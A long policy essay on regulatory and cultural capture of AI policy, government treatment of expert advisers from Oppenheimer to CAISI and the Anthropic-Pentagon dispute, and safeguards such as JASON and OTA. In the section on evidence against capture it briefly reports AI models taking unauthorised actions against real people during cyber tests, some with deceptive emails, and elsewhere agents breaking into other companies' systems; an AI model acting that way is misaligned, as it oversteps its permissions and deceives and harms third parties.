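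Two days before the summit, neither government had explained who would answer the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to a separate EconoTimes article. Even if the channel were well staffed, each government would choose what to report about its own accidents. The channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but neither side could use it to check whether the other was racing. The verification research that the scientists called for in Venice is still at an early stage.

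## Can AI companies capture the advice governments receive?

An American official who wants to know what an unreleased model can do usually has to ask the company that built it. Officials overseeing other industries have also depended on the firms they regulate, and some have ended up serving those firms instead of the public, which is known as regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler described the classic version, in which established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep new competitors out. Later writers added cases in which firms get rules that are too weak, or no rules at all.

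Cultural capture occurs when officials adopt an industry's outlook because they depend on it for information, staff and esteem. It requires no bribes or threats. The law professor James Kwak, who studied how American regulators treated banks before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that officials favour people who seem like them, people of high status and people they already know.

### What would count as evidence

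Agreement between an official and a company doesn't prove either kind of capture, because both may be right. British ministers and Anthropic agreed in April 2026 that Mythos was unusually good at cyber attack, but the ministers had test results from their own institute.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes bad policies that no company wanted and good policies that companies lobbied for. The public interest condition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

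The following tests build on those conditions and extend them to cultural capture.

| Question | Regulatory capture | Cultural capture |
|---|---|---|
| What has to have gone wrong? | A policy leaves the public worse off than an alternative that officials could have chosen | Officials believe something that independent evidence contradicts, or never ask an obvious question |
| What would link this to the industry? | Drafts, emails or testimony showing that officials dropped their own plan after companies objected | Officials who often deal with the companies hold the belief, and similar officials who don't deal with them do not |
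| What would count against capture? | The policy costs the companies money and they opposed it | Officials change their minds when an independent test contradicts a company |
| What proves little by itself? | A meeting, a donation or a former employer | A shared vocabulary |

### What policy experts have noticed

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to ask which methods companies were using to influence American policy. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and people from six American and four European organisations, mostly think tanks. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

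| Method | Interviews that raised it | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university laboratories and research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Refusing to disclose what data a model learned from |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Treating only the engineers who build AI as real experts |
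| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and joint events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose regulation |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, the form of capture that people most often allege.

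The ranking shows which methods experts had noticed, but not which ones changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer showed people a list of methods before asking which mattered, which probably made some easier to recall. The interviews took place before Donald Trump's second term. Wei and colleagues looked only at companies, so the study doesn't show whether philanthropic funders have a similar effect. The lead author was a fellow at a RAND centre that has taken money from Open Philanthropy, the largest of those funders.

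In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a newer and more pessimistic study, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles about large AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a good record of what companies tried to do, but they rarely show what officials would have done otherwise.

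### How a company could shape the advice

A company that controls a model also controls most of the evidence about it. It decides which version evaluators see, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. Evaluators may also worry that they will lose access to the next model if their report is harsh. Livermore had similar control over the data about the X-ray laser. Frontier AI meets three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as encouraging capture: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and concentrated resources.

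The influence that companies gain through hiring is harder to judge. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who helped to found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have benefited it. Other interviewees did not think moves between government and industry mattered much yet. Officials who hope for a job in industry might also treat their future employers leniently while still in government. Researchers could test this by comparing the decisions of officials who later joined AI companies with those of colleagues who stayed. A previous job at an AI laboratory is weaker evidence of bias, because officials also learn what to look for there.

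A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them, so research money can have influence without changing anyone's mind. Universities also lack the computing power to study the largest models, so their researchers often need a company's help and may choose questions that interest the company. One AI ethics researcher recalled a conference conversation with a group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had, though those ties had not stopped them from being critical.

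Companies can influence the agenda by offering officials a ready-made policy before they have decided what they want. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about which safeguards it would add as its models became more capable, and several interviewees feared that regulation would be modeled on such voluntary promises. The former staffer also said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, which they know better than anyone in Congress. Neither tactic amounts to capture if officials still consider alternatives, but a small office may not have time to do so.

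### Has the language of AI safety lowered military standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse the AI safety community, as well as AI companies, of something close to cultural capture. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They argue that AI developers and safety organisations have replaced the engineering meaning of "safety" with a vaguer one, and that armed forces are accepting unreliable systems as a result.

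In safety engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology. Engineers must then show that a particular system stays within that limit in a particular use. For nuclear power, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper bound of a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for each person, roughly what people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risks and let the public and its representatives decide which to accept.

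Engineers set similar limits for safety equipment, such as a valve that shuts down a reactor. At the lowest "safety integrity level", the equipment is allowed to fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed. At the highest level, the limit is 0.001 to 0.01 per cent.

Khlaaf and West object that AI companies' safety frameworks contain no such numbers. The companies aim to show, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining the term. They have also borrowed the term "safety case", which engineers use for a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Khlaaf and West think the Pentagon has followed the companies' example. Its Task Force Lima, which studied how the armed forces could use generative AI, evaluated models' general capabilities instead of applying established military safety methods.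 When the task force ended, the Pentagon created a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

A general test of a model's abilities is weak evidence of how reliably it will translate an intercepted message. Good evidence would take a lot of work to gather. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, and for less than once in 10,000 uses, about 30,000. The trials also have to resemble the real task, which is difficult because conditions in war keep changing.

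But these methods work better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A valve of a given type fails at a fairly steady rate, whereas an attacker who finds one prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can keep using it. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of known attacks may therefore stop very few determined attackers. AI evaluators had a good reason to look for other methods, although the names they chose for those methods are confusing.

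The comparison with nuclear history is also weaker than it looks. Starr's limits were for civilian power stations, whereas officers in Omaha wrote the first nuclear war plan in secret, and no public debate settled how many deaths were acceptable. Starr had also worked for a company that developed reactors, so the standard Khlaaf and West admire came partly from industry.

The biggest gap in Khlaaf and West's argument is that they do not identify a military system that was approved because officials had adopted the AI companies' idea of safety. Their gravest example, Israel's use of AI to help choose targets in Gaza, suggests that an army will use poorly tested systems in a war, but not that it learned to do so from AI safety researchers. They also cite JD Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" over safety, and suggest that he could mock "safety" only because the word had lost its engineering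 meaning. That is possible, but in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, officials openly accepted "imperfect alignment" in exchange for speed, which reads more like overruling the AI safety community than deferring to it.

### Eric Schmidt's investments

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Eric Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The first that it described, in a freight start-up called Beacon, came five months after his appointment. The public could not look these investments up. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rules, and Congress had deliberately put people from industry on the commission. But Walter Shaub, a former head of the government's ethics office, told CNBC that the investments were a conflict of interest.

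Eric Schmidt's investments in AI companies while he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were clearly a conflict of interest, but it is much less clear that they changed the commission's advice. More federal spending on AI would have helped the companies he had invested in along with hundreds of others. Robert Work, the vice chair, had been promoting military AI since his time at the Pentagon, so the commission might well have asked for the money under a different chair. Proving capture would require a recommendation that helped Schmidt's companies in particular and that the other commissioners would not otherwise have made, and nobody has identified one.

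### A testing office that works for industry too

CAISI's official duties create a different kind of conflict. According to NIST, the office is "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. It evaluates companies' models, and it also represents American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The office may therefore have to judge a company's model and also argue against another country's rules for that model.

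ABC News explains that the federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The agency doesn't need a manufacturer's permission to do this, whereas CAISI needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release.

This arrangement makes capture easier, but there is little evidence that it has happened. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in June 2026, before it stopped releasing such reports. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI might now soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. But officials ordered CAISI to stop publishing, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The White House may therefore be more responsible than the companies for the lack of reports.

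### The secret framework and the voluntary pact

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that they commented jointly and wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with these companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

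Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and even the company's employees would have limited access to it.

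Some secrecy makes sense, because detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers improve their own systems. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order made only the tests and the threshold secret, not the framework. A White House official replied that the government didn't have to share everything that was unclassified. Outsiders therefore can't compare the final text with the companies' comments to see which requests officials granted, though that comparison would provide the most direct evidence for or against capture.

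Critics disagree about whom the framework favours. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some smaller and open-weight developers fear customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". That would be close to Stigler's classic version of capture. Others think the exemption for open models helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of a "de facto licensing regime". A group that wants stricter rules objected that only the companies knew the rules.

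On 29 September Trump and the leading companies announced a second arrangement, this time in public. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, try to stop the models from hacking other systems, hire independent auditors and have a board committee at each company review progress. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but Duball (2026) notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

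The pact is a stronger candidate for capture than the August framework because its omissions are easy to see. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' systems, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The government responded by letting the companies police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who attended the meeting, and his wife gave $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025.

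However, Trump already opposed federal legislation on AI and Congress was deadlocked, so he might have offered the companies the same terms without any donation. It would be much better evidence if officials had removed penalties from a draft after the companies complained.

### Evidence against capture

The government put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. It would be unlikely to do either if the AI industry controlled it. These actions are weaker evidence against capture by a few companies, because Anthropic's rivals may have gained from the controls on its models.

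The companies also disagree about policy, as they did over the first draft of Trump's June order. Even at the September meeting, Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke of "very real risks". OpenAI has asked for more support for CAISI, which could bring more scrutiny of OpenAI's own models. But a stronger federal tester might also help the industry argue that state laws are unnecessary.

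Some evaluators have no financial stake in the companies and publish unwelcome results. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it relies on them for access. UK AISI needs cooperation from Anthropic and OpenAI, but by early August 2026 it had disclosed that their models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and some involved deceptive emails. The disclosure was also embarrassing for the institute, which had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards.

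### When a company warns about its own product

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". A warning can help the company that gives it, because it makes the product sound powerful, wins the attention of officials and may lead to rules that a rich company can follow more easily than a small one. But accusations of capture can also be self-serving, and Sacks was a technology investor. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses its title as a name for the tactic of alleging capture to defeat a regulation.

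The more likely a company is to warn of a danger that isn't real, the less an official should learn from its warning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company would warn of a real danger 90 per cent of the time. If warnings are good publicity, the company might also warn 60 per cent of the time when there is no danger, so a warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 27 per cent. If warnings reduce the company's sales, it might warn only 10 per cent of the time when there is no danger, and the estimate should rise to about 69 per cent.

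A company's warning is more likely to be sincere if the company is giving something up, outsiders can check its claim, and it says the same thing in private. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Officials can also ask whether the proposed remedy would hurt the company's competitors more than the company itself.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos does fairly well on these tests. The company kept the model from most customers, and UK AISI confirmed that its abilities were unusual. But the limited release also brought Anthropic a lot of attention and a chance to resume talks with the administration. Officials had good reason to believe Anthropic's claims about the model, but less reason to rely on the company alone for advice about what to do next.

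### How strong is the case for capture?

The record shows conflicts of interest and privileged access. Schmidt was investing in the industry he advised on, and three companies commented on rules that most of their competitors could not read. Those comments probably changed some details of the August framework, because officials needed the companies to take part voluntarily. It is possible, but unproven, that industry influence kept enforcement out of the September pact, that CAISI has softened its findings, or that the vocabulary of AI safety has weakened military standards. Politicians' own preferences explain each outcome about as well. Publishing the August framework alongside the companies' comments on the draft would do more to settle the question than more interviews would.

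## What happens when governments silence or dismiss their experts?

A government can also bias the advice it receives by keeping the experts who agree with it and dropping those who don't. Experts often make this easier by holding back their objections. An adviser with a security clearance sees secret evidence and meets the people who decide, and can lose that access by annoying one senior official. Many advisers will therefore object only on the issues they care about most, or keep quiet.

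Suppose a government has 16 advisers, of whom eight support a new weapon and eight oppose it, and each year it replaces half of the remaining opponents with supporters. After three years, 15 of the 16 favour the weapon, although nobody has changed their mind. A new president who consulted the advisers would hear near-unanimous support and might never learn that the government had replaced most of the opponents.

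### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Edward Teller and others urged the United States to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired the committee. All eight members who met that October advised against the crash programme.

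They thought scientists had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that it would be useful mainly for destroying cities. Making its fuel would use reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. Six members said the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to renounce it first.

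The commissioners also voted three to two against a crash programme, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading members of Congress wanted the bomb. In January 1950 President Truman announced that work on it would go ahead. Oppenheimer and another member, James Conant, neither resigned nor criticised the decision in public. Oppenheimer later testified that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had asked them not to do either.

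Truman had good reason to worry, because Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could still have waited safely, since its large atomic bombs would have deterred an attack while it caught up. The advisers were right to doubt the design they had seen, and calculations in 1950 showed that it would probably fail. When Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, Oppenheimer supported developing it.

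In December 1953 the government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives and a false story he had told security officers in 1943, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one in June 1954, the day before the clearance was due to expire. The commissioners cited his character and associations, not his advice on the bomb. But the commission had known most of the damaging facts when it cleared him in 1947, and its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had been one of the two commissioners who voted for the crash programme to build the bomb. The Energy Department cancelled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

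Some critics stayed in government after the hearing. Rabi, who testified for Oppenheimer, had succeeded him as the committee's chairman and later helped persuade Eisenhower to set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). But until then Eisenhower heard about a nuclear test ban mostly from its opponents, including Strauss. Strauss would have had influence with Eisenhower even without the hearing, but it removed the best-known scientist on the other side and served as a warning to the rest.

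### Nixon's science advisers

PSAC gave Eisenhower a second opinion on the test ban, but Richard Nixon found its members less useful. In 1969 his staff dropped the chemist Franklin Long as their choice to run the National Science Foundation because Long opposed missile defence. After scientists protested, Nixon admitted this was a mistake and offered Long the job again, but Long declined.

The same year, the physicist Richard Garwin led a White House panel that advised the government to stop paying for a supersonic airliner. Nixon wanted the plane, and his staff kept the report secret. In 1970 Garwin, by then a member of PSAC, testified to Congress against the airliner, using only public information. Congress ended the funding in March 1971.

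Nixon had a reasonable complaint, because a president will not speak freely to advisers who may campaign against him. In January 1973, after his re-election, he accepted the resignations of all PSAC members and announced that he was abolishing the White House science office that supported them. He said he wanted a smaller staff, and he cut other offices too, but the advisers' public opposition had left them with few defenders in the White House.

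Congress restored the science office in 1976, but presidents had no comparable committee until 1990. When Ronald Reagan announced his plan for missile defence in March 1983, even his science adviser, George Keyworth, had learned of it only days earlier. Reagan might have ignored a committee's objections, but with no committee in place he could announce the plan before independent scientists had examined it.

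### CAISI in 2025 and 2026

CAISI still tests models, but the government has gradually reduced its independence. The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. When Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He told the office to "enhance" American AI as well as evaluate it.

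Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the post for four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then suing the government. The Commerce Department told The Daily Signal that it had chosen someone else while it was still processing Burns as a new employee. The department did not explain why it had changed its mind, so both accounts could be true.

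His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after about three months. Axios reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also run CAISI until the Commerce Department named a permanent head, which it expected to do within weeks. It had not named one by November.

CAISI also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that in June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public assessments while the government carried out Trump's new order on frontier models. White House staff showed companies the resulting framework in August, but CAISI had not resumed publishing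 in November.

In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and did not name CAISI among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that CAISI's officials had received an informal request to report to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

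CAISI has much less money than its British counterpart, although published figures differ.

| | Associated Press, November 2026 | Transformer, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's yearly funding | $10 million | About $15 million |
| UK AISI's funding by comparison | About eight times as much | Almost six times as much |
| What that implies for UK AISI | About $80 million | Just under $90 million |

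Transformer counts half of a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund for two years, while the Associated Press apparently counts only annual funding from Congress. The two therefore agree fairly well about UK AISI's funding. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

The developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that it could not disclose, so this comparison could understate its work.

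### The case for closer control

Officials can defend these changes because a public report on which model best helps with a pathogen or a cyber attack could be useful to an attacker. But when UK AISI reported how often Mythos completed a simulated attack, it did not explain how to repeat the attack. The danger justifies removing details, and perhaps delaying some reports, more than it justifies stopping all reports for months.

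Political accountability is a stronger argument, because nobody elected CAISI's staff and a president is entitled to choose senior officials he trusts. But if the Washington Post's account is right, the White House removed Burns because of a former employer, before he had made any decisions it could judge him by. A government that rules out people from the leading laboratories will have few candidates who know frontier AI well. An informal reporting line also makes officials less accountable, because Congress can't easily find out who gave an instruction.

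Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience partly supports this view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes results that embarrass AI companies and itself. CAISI could benefit in the same way if it were free to publish. It is too early to know whether the new arrangement has given it more influence.

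### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government can also punish a company for setting conditions on the use of its expertise. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses".

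Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him three days to accept the government's terms. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

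Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract.

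The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Lin blocked the measures before her in March, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)).

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
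| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | No: it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it | Yes: it shapes each new version through training |
| Was this retaliation for speech? | Yes | No: the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
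| Result | Lin struck down the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

The details of the second ruling come from Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and that the company had once suggested officers could phone it to ask for an exception. Although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation, the Pentagon had reason to worry, because commanders can't depend on a tool if they think its maker might withdraw it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war, and that a supplier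 should not have a "private veto".

That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but not to forbid contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was dangerous. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower measure, so it could uphold the exclusion without defending the wider ban. But the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any replacement supplier would now face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being called a security threat.

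By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's ruling too.

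The dispute may also discourage people who had no part in it from speaking up. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could deter professionals from debating AI's dangers.

### When leaving or speaking out has worked

Experts who gain access to officials give up some of their freedom to tell anyone else what they know, and the officials may still not listen. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government to argue for restraint. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and found them easy to discount. Oppenheimer also stayed and kept quiet in 1950, but he still lost his security clearance in 1954.

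Speaking publicly has worked better when someone other than the president could act and outsiders could check the claim without secret information. Both were true in Garwin's case, because Congress controlled the airliner's funding and anyone could study its noise and cost. His testimony was only one reason that Congress stopped the plane, and it may have led to the end of his committee. In 1949 the advisers' report was secret, and the few members of Congress who could read it mostly wanted the bomb.

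Anthropic could go to court, and its refusal led to bills in Congress. It also had many other customers and enough money for lawyers, which an individual expert or a small company would not have.

Leaving quietly has achieved less. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but the work continued, and he had far more influence later as a founder of the Pugwash conferences. CAISI's evaluators can still do useful work inside government as long as officials read their results. An employee who moved to an outside evaluator such as METR could publish again, but would lose access to classified tests and to the officials who use them.

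## Which safeguards keep expert advice reliable?

Officials need advice that doesn't depend on one expert being willing to lose a job or a clearance. Governments have tried several procedures for getting it, and most of the American ones date from the Cold War.

### Independent panels with access to secrets

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly professors, who have security clearances and spend part of each summer in California studying problems for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department. It began in 1960. Government clients propose questions, and the members decide which to take on. The members also choose who joins the group. Because they earn their living elsewhere, they can give a client an unwelcome answer with little risk to their livelihood.

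JASON's clearest success came in 1995, when Bill Clinton had to decide whether a ban on nuclear testing should allow very small explosions. A JASON panel under the physicist Sidney Drell studied the secret data with experienced weapons designers. It found that tests of up to 500 tons would add little to confidence in the existing warheads. That August, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban with no exception for small tests.

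Independence and access don't guarantee good judgment. In 1966 JASON members proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to stop supplies reaching South Vietnam, hoping it would replace the bombing of the North. McNamara had a version built at great expense, but the supplies and the bombing both continued. In 2017 JASON told the Pentagon that artificial general intelligence was a small field that got more attention than its success warranted. That described the field fairly at the time but was a poor guide to the next ten years.

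JASON has twice survived the loss of a Pentagon contract because it had more than one client. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its contract after JASON, which controls its own membership, refused to add three people DARPA wanted. Another Pentagon office took over the contract. In March 2019 the Pentagon told MITRE, the non-profit that manages JASON, that it would not renew the contract, because it now needed one study instead of several. Members of Congress objected, and the agency that looks after American nuclear warheads stepped in to pay for JASON's work. A panel on frontier AI that depended on a single office would be much easier to close.

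### A technical office for Congress

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the president's experts. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, approved its studies. For each study, the staff set up an advisory panel that included people with opposing interests. The final report usually laid out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one.

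In 1984, while Edward Teller was promoting the X-ray laser, the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper on missile defence in space for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Carter, who had access to classified information, concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it. Congress therefore had a well-informed second opinion, although it went on paying for the research.

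Studies by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) often took more than a year, so some arrived after members had voted. Some Republicans also thought the office leaned towards the Democrats. After Republicans won both houses, they ended its funding in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by providing money.

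The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has had its own technology assessment team since 2019. In November 2026, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers. But a caucus has no budget for analysts, so its members will have to judge these briefings largely by themselves.

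### Rules on conflicts of interest and open meetings

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is meant to stop interest groups from advising the government in private. A committee that includes outsiders must have a charter and a fair balance of views, announce its meetings, open most of them to the public and release its papers. Under separate ethics rules, members who serve as individual experts must report their investments and stay out of matters that would affect those investments.

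These rules have large gaps. Committees can close meetings to discuss secrets, and the CIA's committees are exempt altogether. Agencies can waive the conflict-of-interest rules for an expert they badly need. Financial reports are usually confidential, so the public could not look up Eric Schmidt's AI investments. Committee members who represent an industry don't have to file these reports.

Officials can also avoid the act by consulting companies without making them members of a committee. Vice President Dick Cheney's energy policy task force consulted many energy companies in 2001, and an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the act did not apply because only officials had a vote. The AI companies that commented on the secret testing framework in 2026 were probably outside the act for the same reason.

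Openness also does not stop the government from abolishing a committee. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including those on a board that was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

### Written dissents and competing teams

American intelligence estimates record disagreements between agencies, so that a president can see when a joint conclusion is disputed. During the missile gap debate, the Army and Navy recorded their lower, more accurate forecasts of Soviet missile numbers this way.

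The October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq shows how readers can miss a dissent. Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it was buying aluminium tubes that might suit uranium centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were for something else. Both were right about the tubes. But the public version of the estimate said only that some specialists disagreed, without saying who they were, and few senators seem to have read the secret version. Recording dissents did not help on chemical and biological weapons, because no agency dissented from the mistaken view that Iraq had them.

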